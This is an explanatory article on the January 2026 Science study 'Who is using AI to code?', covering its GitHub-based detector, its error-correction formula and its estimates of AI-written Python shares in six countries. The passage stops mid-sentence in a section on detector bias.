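# Country differences in AI-written code: the January 2026 Science study and the evidence around it

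## The study and the terms needed to read it

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in the journal *Science*, estimates how much new code generative AI writes and how that amount differs between countries. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and many programmers use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The study covers the public work of 160,097 programmers in the United States, France, Germany, India, Russia and China from 2019 through 2024. Its authors trained a detector, a classifier that estimates the probability that AI wrote a given piece of code, and ran it on that work.

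The Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that, by the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The researchers wanted these figures in large part because barriers to using generative AI could widen income gaps between countries if the technology raises productivity as much as its proponents expect.

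The study's four authors are Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke. All list the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, as an affiliation. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti, the lead author, devised the main method and did the study as part of a PhD at the Hub. Daniotti now works at Utrecht. Wachs is also an associate professor at Corvinus University of Budapest. Neffke leads the Hub's Transforming Economies group and is a professor at the Interdisciplinary Transformation University in Linz. Austrian and Hungarian research funds paid for the work. The authors declared no competing interests, which matters because some of the usage data in this field comes from companies that sell the models.

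### Why surveys and experiments had left the question open

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) first asked whether machine learning could measure people's use of generative AI over time without relying on self-reports. If it could, they wanted to know how fast use was growing, whether it differed between countries and between groups of people, and how it affected programmers' output. The country comparison is one part of the paper, and much of the rest concerns productivity. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that going from no AI use to the American level of 29% raises a programmer's quarterly contributions by 3.6%, and that the whole gain goes to experienced programmers.

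Surveys had already gathered much information on who uses AI, but often for one country at a time. Comparing six countries requires similar samples from the same period, which earlier international work did not quite have. *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) used survey data on firms and found differences between countries. But the surveys weighted their samples differently and covered different periods, so the rates can't be compared with much confidence. The paper also covered AI in general, and its data go back to before generative AI.

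People may also misreport what they do. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, noted that survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They suspected social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. To test for it, they asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use, assuming that people are franker about others, and found a significant gap between the two. The bias could be quite different in size among professional programmers. The stigma of using AI may vary between countries. If programmers in one country feel freer to admit to using AI than programmers in another, a survey will show a gap even if both groups use it equally.

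Experiments avoid self-report and are well suited to showing what AI causes, but they typically do not measure how much people use it. In a randomised trial, researchers give an AI tool to some workers, chosen by chance, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups produce. A natural experiment instead relies on an outside event, such as a ban or a company's decision to release a tool to some people before others. In both designs, a person typically counts as "treated" as soon as they have access to the tool, so someone who opened it once is grouped with someone who let it write half of a project. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), for instance, ran three field experiments with software developers and found that code contributions increased by roughly 13.6%. That figure can help an employer decide whether to buy the tool, but it does not measure what share of the developers'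 code came from AI.

Surveys and experiments also tend to follow people for a short time. Daniotti and colleagues wanted six years of data, including the years before the tools existed, so they needed records that programmers had been creating anyway.

### GitHub, commits, functions and Python

Programmers write computer programs as text files, which they revise constantly, often in groups whose members have never met. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest website for storing, sharing and jointly editing these files. In October 2025 it had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, as heise online reported in *GitHub* (2025). Many of the projects are open source, meaning that anyone may read the code and reuse it under the terms of its licence. Researchers can download open-source projects together with their history of changes. They cannot see the code that companies keep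 private, so the study leaves it out.

A project's history is a series of commits. A commit is one recorded set of changes to the project's code, from a corrected typo to thousands of new lines. GitHub's *Commits*, a help page for new users, compares making a commit to saving a file after editing it, but each commit has an identifier that ties together the exact changes, the time, and the person who made them. A researcher who also knows the developer's country can use the commit as a dated sample of code from that country. An ordinary commit does not show whether the person typed the code or copied it from ChatGPT, which is why Daniotti and colleagues built the detector.

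They applied it to functions rather than whole commits, which vary too much in size and content. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one task. For example, a programmer might write a function that converts temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, name it, and use that name wherever the conversion is needed. Functions are small enough to measure finely but still contain something substantial to judge. They extracted 5 million functions from 31 million commits.

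The percentages leave out code that sits outside any function. They cover only functions that a developer created or substantially changed during the period, and a three-line function counts as much as a three-hundred-line one. If AI tends to write longer or shorter functions than people do, its share of lines will differ from its 29% share of functions.

Python is a general-purpose programming language that is relatively easy to read and popular for data analysis and machine learning. According to GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report, it became the most used language on the site in 2024, the last year of the study's data. Even so, the study cites an estimate that Python makes up only about 17% of the code on GitHub.

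The six figures describe Python functions in public projects on one website, a much narrower category than the "new software code" in the title of the Complexity Science Hub's announcement. Daniotti and colleagues argue that the result may still generalise, since their 29% estimate for the United States is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own programmers. This comparison gives some support to the American estimate, but because both companies are American, it does not test the estimates for the other five countries or the gaps between them.

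### Share of code and share of users

The study's AI-written share is the estimated percentage of a sample's new or substantially changed Python functions that AI wrote, corrected for the detector's errors. It is easy to confuse with the user share, which is the percentage of people in a group who use AI at all. "AI-written" is a slight simplification, because the authors set out to identify code written with substantial AI assistance, and a programmer may well have asked for it, checked it and altered a few lines.

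The two shares can differ widely. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, based on a nationally representative survey. Among those with jobs, 23% had used it for work at least once in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. Yet AI assisted only 1% to 5% of all working hours.

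Some arithmetic shows how the two quantities relate. Suppose that all programmers in a country write the same number of functions. Then

AI-written share = user share × average share of their functions that users leave to AI.

If 60 in 100 programmers in one country use AI, each for a quarter of their functions, the AI-written share is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. If only 30 in 100 use it in a second country, but for half of their functions, the share is also 15%. A survey would show twice as many users in the first country, but a study of code would show no difference. These figures assume that all programmers write the same number of functions. If the 30 users in the second country wrote twice as many functions as their colleagues, the AI-written share there would rise from 15% to about 23%, even though no one had started using AI or was using it for a larger share of their functions.

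So a survey and the *Science* study can rank the same countries differently without either being wrong. A country where most programmers try AI now and then may rank below one where a minority uses it all day. Averages for a whole workforce are also a poor guide to programmers' use of AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that AI had reached many occupations and tasks in the United States, but that in most of them fewer than half of the workers had adopted it. They also found large differences in adoption between people who do very similar work.

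The study's other percentages are also shares of code. Daniotti and colleagues report 37% for Americans who had just joined GitHub and 27% for the most experienced users there. The percentage of newcomers who use AI at all could be much higher than 37%, but they do not report it.

### Versions and dates

The authors released a first preprint, a version made public before peer review, on 10 June 2025 and submitted the paper to *Science* nine days later. They revised the preprint on 20 November. *Science* accepted the paper on 29 December, published it online on 22 January 2026 and printed it in the 19 February issue. The public replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), include an AI score for each function and the corrected share for each country and year, with its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty.

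In their first preprint, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) analyzed a much larger body of code than in the published version and found slightly different shares.

| | First preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| Commits | 80 million | over 30 million |
| Functions | 31 million | 5 million |
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
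| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

No country's figure moved by more than two percentage points, which is reassuring given that the authors discarded more than half of the commits and most of the functions. France and Germany changed places, but their order probably means nothing, and a one-point gap anywhere in the results is just as doubtful. The gap between the United States and China, 17 points in the published version, is large enough that revisions of this size hardly affect it.

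In the abstract, the authors wrote that AI "currently" writes 29% of American Python functions, but their data stop at the end of 2024, a year before the paper appeared. Most AI help with programming in 2024 was a suggested line in an editor or an answer in a chat window. Coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps and edit files and run code themselves, were not yet common. By September 2026 they started more than 40% of the proposed changes on GitHub, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Google put AI's contribution to its own new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Neither figure uses the study's unit, so they cannot extend its series past 2024, but they make it very unlikely that the level of 29% still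 holds. They do not show whether the gaps between the six countries have grown or shrunk.

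## How the study detects AI-written code and computes a country's share

To estimate a country's share, Daniotti and colleagues chose programmers, assigned each one to a country, extracted the functions they wrote, scored each function with the detector, and corrected the average score for the detector's errors. The June 2025 preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* gives many of the settings, but some may have changed before publication, as the sample sizes did.

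### Choosing programmers and placing them in countries

The researchers assigned programmers to countries using the location that GitHub users can list in their public profiles. They collected all commits to open-source Python projects by 100,097 American users. To limit the amount of computation, they randomly sampled developers in France, Germany, India, Russia and China, taking 2,000 per country for each year from 2019 through 2024. These 60,000 developers and the Americans make up the study's total of 160,097.

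People can leave their profile location blank, enter a joke, or forget to update it after moving abroad. As a check, the researchers counted each country's users by profile and by IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, and found that the counts matched closely. GitHub also uses IP addresses for its public counts of developers in each economy. The match makes it unlikely that profiles badly miscount any country's users. But totals can match even when many users are assigned to the wrong country, and the comparison doesn't test whether programmers who state a location use AI as much as those who don't.

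Profiles are better than IP addresses for locating the programmers in China and Russia who connect through a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. An IP address would place them abroad, but their profiles still list Shanghai or Moscow.

The American figure is the most precise of the six, because it covers all the American users the researchers identified rather than a sample of them. For the other countries, if the true share is 20% and each programmer uses AI to write either all of their functions or none, a random sample of 2,000 programmers has a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then nearly two points either side. Most programmers mix AI code with their own, which reduces the error, but a few very productive programmers can dominate a sample of functions, which increases it. An error of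 a point or two could easily swap two countries that are adjacent in the ranking, but would change little else in the order.

The five smaller samples also contain a new draw of people each year. If India's share rises, the researchers cannot tell whether the same programmers now use AI more or new programmers who use it heavily have joined GitHub. They can follow individuals in the American data, so their estimates of AI's effect on productivity cover only Americans.

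### From commits to functions

Many commits change only a line or two of an existing function. If a programmer corrects one line of a function from 2017, a score for the whole function would mostly reflect the old code rather than how the programmer works now. In the preprint, the researchers therefore kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. A 20-line function needed at least 17 changed lines, and an entirely new function always qualified. The published paper probably uses the same rule, since it describes its functions in the same words as the preprint.

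This rule excludes much AI assistance. If a programmer adds three lines to the middle of an old fifty-line function, the function does not enter the data, whether Copilot suggested the lines or the programmer wrote them unaided. The AI-written share therefore measures the writing of new blocks of code and gives little information about the small repairs that take up much of a programmer's time. If programmers use AI more readily for new functions than for repairs, AI's share of all changes is lower than its share of new functions.

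The published study has about one function for every six commits. The other commits presumably changed too few lines of any function, or changed something else, such as documentation or settings.

### Building the training set

A classifier needs examples with known labels, and programmers on GitHub rarely label their AI-written code. For examples of human code, the researchers used functions from 2018, before any AI model could write useful code.

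Because programming styles change, Daniotti and colleagues supplemented older human code with human-written functions from 2022 and 2024. A classifier that compares human functions from 2018 with AI functions from several years later may learn to separate old code from new code. It would then label more human code as AI-written each year, and the study would find growing AI use even if there were none. The newer human functions came from the HumanEval datasets, collections of programming problems that other researchers built to test whether AI-written code works. The preprint gives a total of 4,000 human functions but not the number of recent ones. Solutions to short test problems may also differ from what a programmer writes inside a large project, so the additions probably reduce the problem without removing it.

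The researchers made the AI-written examples from the human-written ones in two steps. They gave each human-written function to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and asked it to describe in English what the function does, what input it needs and what output it returns. They then gave only this description to a different language model and asked it to write the code. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

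For example, one model might describe in a sentence what a 2018 function for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius does. The other would write its own version from that sentence, perhaps with longer variable names and a comment explaining the formula. The training set then has a human-written and an AI-written function that do the same job. Without this matching, a classifier could score well by recognising the topic, for instance if the human examples were mostly about websites and the AI examples mostly about sorting lists.

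Earlier researchers used a single model both to describe a function and to rewrite it. Daniotti and colleagues thought this made the copy too similar to the original. A model that still has the human code in its context can reuse the names and structure, which a model given only a description would have to come up with itself.

A model wrote each of the resulting AI functions in one go, and nobody edited them. Most AI-written code on GitHub contains more human work. For example, a programmer in 2024 might have accepted two suggested lines, typed three, and renamed the variables. Such a function has no obviously right label, and the training set contains no examples of it.

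### How the detector scores a function

The detector builds on GraphCodeBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of code. GraphCodeBERT converts a function into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures features of the code. It uses the function's words and symbols, its comments, and its data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. In the temperature example, the data flow records that the Celsius value depends on the Fahrenheit value, whatever they are named.

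The researchers added a final layer that turns this list of numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. They then trained the whole system on their labelled examples, including the parts that GraphCodeBERT's makers had already trained. The approach closely follows GPTSniffer, an earlier detector of ChatGPT's code that used an older model, CodeBERT. The detector reads only the first 512 tokens of a function, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and ignores the rest. It has no explicit rules, such as "many comments suggest AI", so it is hard to say why a particular function received a high score.

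In the preprint, the researchers trained the detector on 80% of the labelled functions and tested it on the other 20%. In the published version, the detector has a ROC AUC of 0.96 on functions outside the training data. Turning its probabilities into yes-or-no labels requires a threshold, such as 50%. A lower threshold catches more AI-written code but also mislabels more human code. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it.

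An AUC of 0.96 means that if you pick one AI-written function and one human-written function at random from the test set, the AI-written one gets the higher score 96% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

The AUC does not mean that the detector labels 96% of functions correctly, and it does not determine either error rate at a particular threshold. Daniotti and colleagues also report an "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95. This presumably means the detector caught about 95% of the AI-written functions, although the preprint gave a different measure, average precision, in the same place.

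These scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers trained the detector for ten rounds and kept the version that did best on the held-out functions, and they seem to have used the same functions to grade it. More importantly, the held-out functions came from the same sources and the same three OpenAI models as the training data. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written code, criticises the field for mostly testing detectors on data that resemble the training data, often with few programming languages and few AI models. Such tests are weak evidence of how a detector performs elsewhere. Using a single language is fine for a study of Python, but the narrow choice of models is a weakness because programmers could use many others.

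### Correcting the average for the detector's errors

Counting the functions that a detector labels as AI-written gives a misleading total, even if the detector is good. If it mislabels 10% of human-written functions, it will label 10% of functions as AI-written even in a year when no AI tools existed. The researchers corrected for this algebraically.

Let *s* be the true AI-written share in a sample and *d* the detected rate, the share of functions that the detector labels as AI-written. Let *t* be the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The detector labels a fraction *t* of the AI-written functions, which make up *s* of the sample, and a fraction *f* of the human-written ones, which make up the remaining 1 − *s*. So

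*d* = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*).

Multiplying out the last term gives *d* = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *s*. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*t* − *f*) gives the formula that the study uses:

*s* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

or, in words,

AI-written share = (detected rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The researchers estimated *t* and *f* from test functions whose true labels they knew. They got *d* by running the detector on the code from GitHub.

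Here is an illustrative example, with round error rates that are not the study's own. Suppose that the true positive rate is 90%, the false positive rate is 10%, and the detector labels 332 of 1,000 functions as AI-written. The formula gives (0.332 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.232 / 0.80 = 0.29, or 29%. Counting the functions confirms it:

| | Functions | Labelled as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 290 | 261 |
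| Human-written | 710 | 71 |
| Total | 1,000 | 332 |

The detector misses 29 AI-written functions and wrongly labels 71 human-written ones as AI, so the raw count is 42 too high. The correction lowers the estimate here because most of the functions are human-written, and so more of them are mislabeled. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when the detected rate is 50%, and above that the correction raises the estimate.

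The formula can give a negative share if the detected rate falls below the false positive rate. Dividing by 0.80 also magnifies random error, so an error of one point in the detected rate becomes an error of 1.25 points in the share. A weaker detector, with *t* and *f* closer together, would magnify it more.

The preprint describes the formula as a correction to averaged probabilities, which differs slightly from counting labels. For example, two functions with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6. The algebra still works if *t* is the average score of AI-written functions and *f* is the average score of human-written ones.

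Averaging over many functions makes an imperfect detector useful for countries. For their productivity analysis, the researchers also estimated each programmer's AI use at different times, using eight functions per estimate in the main results. With the illustrative error rates above, and if the functions are independent of one another, an estimate from eight functions has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so it gives very little information about one programmer in one week. With 10,000 functions, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. However, a larger sample reduces only random error. If the values of *t* and *f* are wrong for real code, adding more functions won't correct the estimate.

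Code from before the AI tools offers a partial check. In the preprint, the corrected American share for 2020 is 0%, as it should be, so the false positive rate from the test functions seems to have suited real American code at that time. The check can't confirm the true positive rate, because there was practically no AI-written code to detect in 2020. It also can't rule out that human programmers wrote differently by 2024, perhaps because they had picked up habits from reading AI-written code.

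The researchers also tested whether false positives were more common among more active programmers. Before AI tools were available, any differences in detected AI use had to come from the detector's errors. They found no statistically significant relationship between these errors and how much code people contributed or how many new software libraries they tried. This gives some support to comparisons between American programmers, but comparing countries also requires assuming that the error rates are the same in all six.

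### Tests on newer models and real conversations

The detector's training set included code from three models. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, the study's replication files, Daniotti and colleagues also ran the detector on code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. It still recognised AI-written code, though somewhat less accurately, and improved when the researchers retrained it on code from the newer models.

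This is better evidence than the original test because the code came from models, and in two cases companies, that were absent from the training data. One of the models, o3, also works through a problem at length before answering, unlike the three models in the training set. But the test matters mainly for future use of the method, because the study's data end in 2024 and programmers wrote hardly any of that code with these four models. Extending the series into 2026 would require retraining the detector, probably more than once, and checking that each new version gave similar results for the earlier years.

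The researchers also tested the detector on code that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Accuracy was again somewhat lower than in the main test. This result is more relevant to the published shares because the models are from the right period and the requests came from people rather than from the researchers' own two-step procedure. People ask for code in many ways, such as pasting in half-finished programs, complaining about an error, or asking for a change to the previous answer.

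If the detector misses more AI-written code in practice than in the main test, the true positive rate in the formula is too high and the corrected share comes out too low. The published levels may therefore be underestimates. WildChat conversations still end at the model's answer, so they do not show what programmers changed before committing the code. Heavy editing would probably make the code harder to detect.

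### The public dataset

The researchers put 3.12 gigabytes of data on Dryad, a public repository for research data. The replication files contain the estimates for each country and year, and the labelled Python functions with the detector's predictions. Other researchers can compute the error rates themselves from the labels and predictions, or put different error rates into the formula to see how the results change. Separate files contain the scores from the tests on newer models and WildChat, and the data behind the productivity estimates.

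The researchers did not republish the code they collected from GitHub, so anyone who wants to try a different detector on the same functions would have to download the projects again and match them up.

The file of scores for individual US functions gives an exact date and an anonymous user identifier for each one. The file for the other five countries gives only the year and has no user identifier, so readers cannot use it to check, for example, whether a few prolific programmers dominate the Chinese sample.

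The published figures may slightly overstate the American lead at the end of 2024. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the American share reached nearly 30% in the last quarter of that year, but the dataset gives the other countries' estimates by year. If these are averages over the whole of 2024, they are probably a little lower than the same countries' shares in the last quarter.

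## What the study found in each of the six countries

The last two columns of this table use the published figures to show how far each country was behind the United States at the end of 2024.

| | AI-written share | Points behind the US | As a percentage of the US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | – | 100% |
| France | 24% | 5 | 83% |
| Germany | 23% | 6 | 79% |
| India | 20% | 9 | 69% |
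| Russia | 15% | 14 | 52% |
| China | 12% | 17 | 41% |

The main text of the *Science* article gives numbers for only four of the six countries. Daniotti and colleagues call the other two, Russia and China, "late adopters", and the 15% and 12% figures for them come from the Complexity Science Hub's announcement.

France and Germany changed places after the first preprint, and their order still differs between published sources. The Hub's announcement puts France at 24% and Germany at 23%, but the summary that *Science* printed with *Who is using AI to code?* reverses the two figures. If each country's standard error is about 0.9 points, as estimated earlier, the difference between two countries has a standard error of √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points, which is more than the one-point gap between France and Germany. The three-point gap between Germany and India is a little over two standard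 errors, and the three-point gap between Russia and China is nearly three, because lower shares have smaller errors. India's five-point lead over Russia is about four standard errors. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the rest of the order, although this calculation ignores any errors that the detector makes more in one country than in another.

### The American rise

The American share was 0% in 2020, about 5% in 2022 and nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024, so about five-sixths of the increase came after 2022.

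Daniotti and colleagues plot the American series with 95% confidence intervals and find abrupt rises that coincide with three events. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone with an account ask for a whole function in plain English. The third rise came with models that were considerably better at programming, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and similar models from other companies.

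Copilot seems to have had a small effect compared with what followed, because the share was only about 5% in the year after the preview. GitHub had restricted the preview to people on a waiting list and began charging most users in June 2022, whereas ChatGPT was free. That may explain part of the difference, but the timing of the jumps can't show which tool people were using, since some programmers probably heard about ChatGPT in the news and then signed up for Copilot.

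The jumps are also some evidence that the detector is detecting AI-written code. If it were misclassifying newer human programming styles as AI, the estimated share would probably rise gradually over several years. Millions of people are unlikely to change how they write functions within a few months of a product launch unless they are using the product.

### The five other countries

The yearly estimates for the other countries can show a trend, but not whether French programmers, for instance, responded to ChatGPT faster than German ones.

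France and Germany were the first to follow the United States. India started later, but *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, an announcement from IT:U, the Austrian university where Neffke teaches, describes "strong acceleration since 2023" there. By the end of 2024, India was only three or four percentage points behind the two European countries.

Growth in Russia and China was slower but still substantial. In 2024, Chinese programmers on GitHub were well behind those in the other countries in the study, but the AI-written share of their code, 12%, was more than twice the American share two years earlier.

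### Whether the American lead was shrinking

*Who is using AI to code?* describes the American figure in its *Science* abstract as "a shrinking lead over other countries", and elsewhere in the article describes the lead as "clear and sustained". The abstract in the replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, has "a modest and shrinking lead". A lead can be both sustained and shrinking, but whether this one was shrinking depends on how you measure it.

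There are at least three reasonable ways to compare two countries. You can subtract one country's share from the other's to get a gap in percentage points, divide one share by the other to get a ratio, or measure the delay, which is how long ago the leading country had the share that the follower has now.

Suppose that one country follows exactly the same path as another, one year later. The numbers in this example are invented:

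| Year | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Follower as a percentage of leader | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 | 20% | 1 year |
| 2 | 17% | 5% | 12 | 29% | 1 year |
| 3 | 29% | 17% | 12 | 59% | 1 year |
| 4 | 35% | 29% | 6 | 83% | 1 year |

The follower's time lag behind the leader never shrinks. Between the first and second years, the gap in points triples but the ratio improves, so one person could say that the follower is falling behind and another that it is catching up. In the fourth year, the gap in points halves only because the leader has slowed down. This pattern is common when a technology spreads, since growth tends to be slow at first, then fast, then slow again once most of the likely users have adopted it.

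The American share rose by about 24 percentage points between 2022 and the end of 2024. France ended at 24%, so it could have gained as many points only if it had started from zero. The other four countries ended below 24%, so they must have gained fewer. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the American lead in percentage points grew over those four countries and did not shrink over France.

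This is less certain if the other countries' figures are averages over the whole of 2024. A country growing at the average American pace since 2022, about 10 points a year, would gain nearly 4 points between the middle of the year and the middle of the last quarter. A correction of that size could make the American lead over France and Germany very small, and would leave it unclear whether the lead over India had grown since 2022. It would not change the conclusion for Russia and China. The United States led them by 14 and 17 points respectively by the end of 2024, and it could not have led either by more than about 5 points in 2022, because its own share was only about 5% then.

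The followers look better when their shares are compared with the American share as a ratio, at least in India's case. If India's share was 1% or 2% in 2022, which would fit its description as an initial laggard, it rose from 20% or 40% of the American level to 69%. The authors may have had something like this in mind when they wrote of a shrinking lead. They may also have been looking at the last year or so of the series, when the American lead over some countries could have narrowed in points as well. Readers can check both possibilities against the yearly shares and standard errors in the replication files.

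By a rough estimate, the other five countries were all less than two years behind the United States. If the American share rose in a straight line from 5% in the middle of 2022 to 29% in the middle of the last quarter of 2024, it passed China's 12% in about March 2023. The 17-point gap between the two countries then amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Russia was about 17 months behind the United States, India 11, Germany 7 and France 6. If the five countries' figures are averages for 2024, each delay is four or five months shorter, which would put France less than two months behind. The estimates are rough because the American share rose in jumps. China might also take longer than 20 months to reach 29%, since its share had been growing more slowly than the American share did from the same level.

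### What "catching up fast" refers to

News reports often repeat the phrase "catching up fast", which Neffke used about India in the Complexity Science Hub's announcement. Neffke added that Russia and China still lagged. The headline of ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* mentions developers in "another country" who are catching up fast, and the article correctly identifies the country as India.

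Daniotti and colleagues use the same words about India in their discussion, but they also claim more broadly that "other major countries are quickly catching up". This sentence begins with "However" and directly follows one about why AI use may be lower in countries like China and Russia, so the "other major countries" are most likely France, Germany and India. It is not a finding that China was closing the gap by the end of 2024.

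Wachs suggested in the announcement that China might soon do so, because of recent progress by Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. The prediction is reasonable, but the study has no data to test it.

### Wrong dates and other misreadings

The study's data end in December 2024, so the 29% can't describe any part of 2025. Some of the confusion about this comes from the Complexity Science Hub's own announcement, which dates the 29% to "early 2025" in its opening but correctly to the end of 2024 in the summary a few lines below. The announcement also quotes Wachs as saying that DeepSeek's breakthroughs were "released after our data ends in early 2025". Wachs may have meant that the breakthroughs came in early 2025, after the data ended, which would be accurate for DeepSeek's best-known model, R1. Without commas, the sentence seems to say that the data ran into 2025. ITPro dates the 29% correctly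 but reprints this quotation, so its readers get both dates.

Misdating the figure by a few weeks hardly matters, but the abstract's "currently" might lead a reader to date it to late 2025, which is a more serious error. The American share had been growing by about 10 points a year, so if that pace continued, it would have been nearer 40% than 29% by then.

Some reports also round the US figure up. TUN's *AI Now Writes Nearly One-Third of New Code, Global Study Finds* says that AI helped to create "about one in three" new software functions in the United States, and the Hub's announcement uses "around one-third". Three in ten would be closer. One-third is about four points above the study's figure, a difference almost as large as the gap between the United States and France.

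ITPro's *AI coding tools are booming* wrongly reported, from the first preprint, that 30.1% of Python functions "came from US contributors", 24.3% from users in Germany, and so on down to China's 11.7%. Each percentage is the AI-written share of one country's functions, not that country's share of the world's functions. The six percentages add up to 126.3%, so they can't be parts of one total. They also don't measure how much code a country produces. A country with a low AI-written share could still produce more AI-written code than one with a high share if its programmers wrote enough functions.

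### What the gaps could mean for output

The study's productivity estimate, which covers only American programmers, gives a rough idea of how much output a gap between countries could represent.

Daniotti and colleagues compared each programmer with themselves, testing whether they make more commits than usual in quarters when AI writes more of their code than usual. They used a regression with user and quarter fixed effects to control for stable differences between people, such as talent, and for changes that affect everyone in a given quarter. The 3.6% increase in commits at a 29% AI share comes from this comparison. The result was similar for commits that change several files and for commits that add new libraries (packages of existing code that programmers build on). At the same level of AI use, programmers also tried 2.7% more new combinations of libraries.

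The increase in commits was 6.2% for senior programmers, while the estimate for early-career programmers was not statistically significant. The authors suggest that senior programmers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

To apply this to a gap between countries, you can scale the effect in proportion. The United States and China are 17 points apart, so the difference in output would be

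3.6% × 17 / 29 ≈ 2.1%.

For senior programmers alone, the same calculation gives about 3.6%. The authors looked for thresholds and other nonlinear effects in the American data and found little evidence of them, which gives some support to proportional scaling. But nobody tested whether the American effect holds in China. Programmers there may use different models than Americans do, and for different kinds of work. Their mix of experience may differ too. American newcomers to GitHub use AI more than the most experienced users do but seem to benefit less. If the same is true elsewhere, a country with many newcomers could have a high AI-written share and still gain little from it.

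The 3.6% may be too low. The study's measure of how much each programmer uses AI is noisy, which makes a real relationship look weaker. When the authors corrected for this noise, their estimates increased substantially. Experiments on how quickly programmers finish tasks also found larger effects. The authors averaged several of these experiments and got a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at a 29% share, which would mean a difference of about 3.5% to 9.2% between the United States and China.

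The estimate may also be too high. Fixed effects do not remove things that change over time for one person. Someone who starts an ambitious new project may use AI more and commit more, even if AI has no effect on their output. Commits are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because a programmer can divide the same work into two commits or ten. The authors did not measure code quality, which they leave to future research.

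Daniotti and colleagues estimate that the United States spends $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year on labour for coding, so a 3.6% increase in commits is worth $23 billion to $38 billion. Scaled proportionally, about $13 billion to $22 billion of that comes from the United States having a 29% share of AI-written code instead of China's 12%. These estimates assume that the extra commits are as valuable as the others and that the results for public Python code apply to all programming. The total would fall to between $4 billion and $6 billion if AI raised productivity only in Python, but would be between $38 billion and $167 billion if calculated from the effects found in the experiments.

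These estimates are much less stable than the country shares. The American share changed by about one point between the first preprint and the published paper, but the estimated value more than doubled. ITPro's article on the preprint gave a range of $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion.

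## How far the measurement itself could produce the gaps

Daniotti and colleagues corrected every country's average using error rates measured on test functions whose authorship they knew. If the detector works better on American code than on Chinese code, part of the gap between the two countries comes from the detector. The gap could also be misleading if the programmers on GitHub are fairly typical of all programmers in one country but unusual in the other.

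### A detector that works less well in one country

Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI-written functions in most countries but only 70% in one, perhaps because programmers there use different models. Suppose also that it mislabels 10% of human-written functions everywhere, and that AI writes 20% of this country's functions. The detector then labels 22% of the country's functions as AI-written, made up of 14% that are (70% of 20%) and 8% that are not (10% of 80%). A researcher who assumes the usual 90% catch rate would estimate the AI-written share as (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 15%, which is a quarter below the true share.

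A country where the detector mislabels less human code can give exactly the same result. In this invented comparison, Country A has the low true positive rate and Country B has a low false positive rate:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True AI-written share | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Detected rate | 22% | 22% |
| Share after the standard correction | 15% | 15% |
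| The same calculation for 2020, before AI tools | 0% | −6% |

The last row shows how to tell them apart. As in the American check for 2020, a corrected share well above or below zero before AI tools means that the country's false positive rate differs from the assumed one. Readers can look for this in the yearly estimates in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?*. But Country A would pass this test even if the detector caught only 10% of its AI-written code, because there was no such code to miss before AI tools. Estimates from that period therefore can't show whether the detector misses more AI-written code in China than in the United States.

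What can be calculated is how bad the detector would have to be. If AI really wrote 29% of functions in all six countries, and the detector caught 90% in the United States with 10% false positives everywhere, these true positive rates would produce the published figures:

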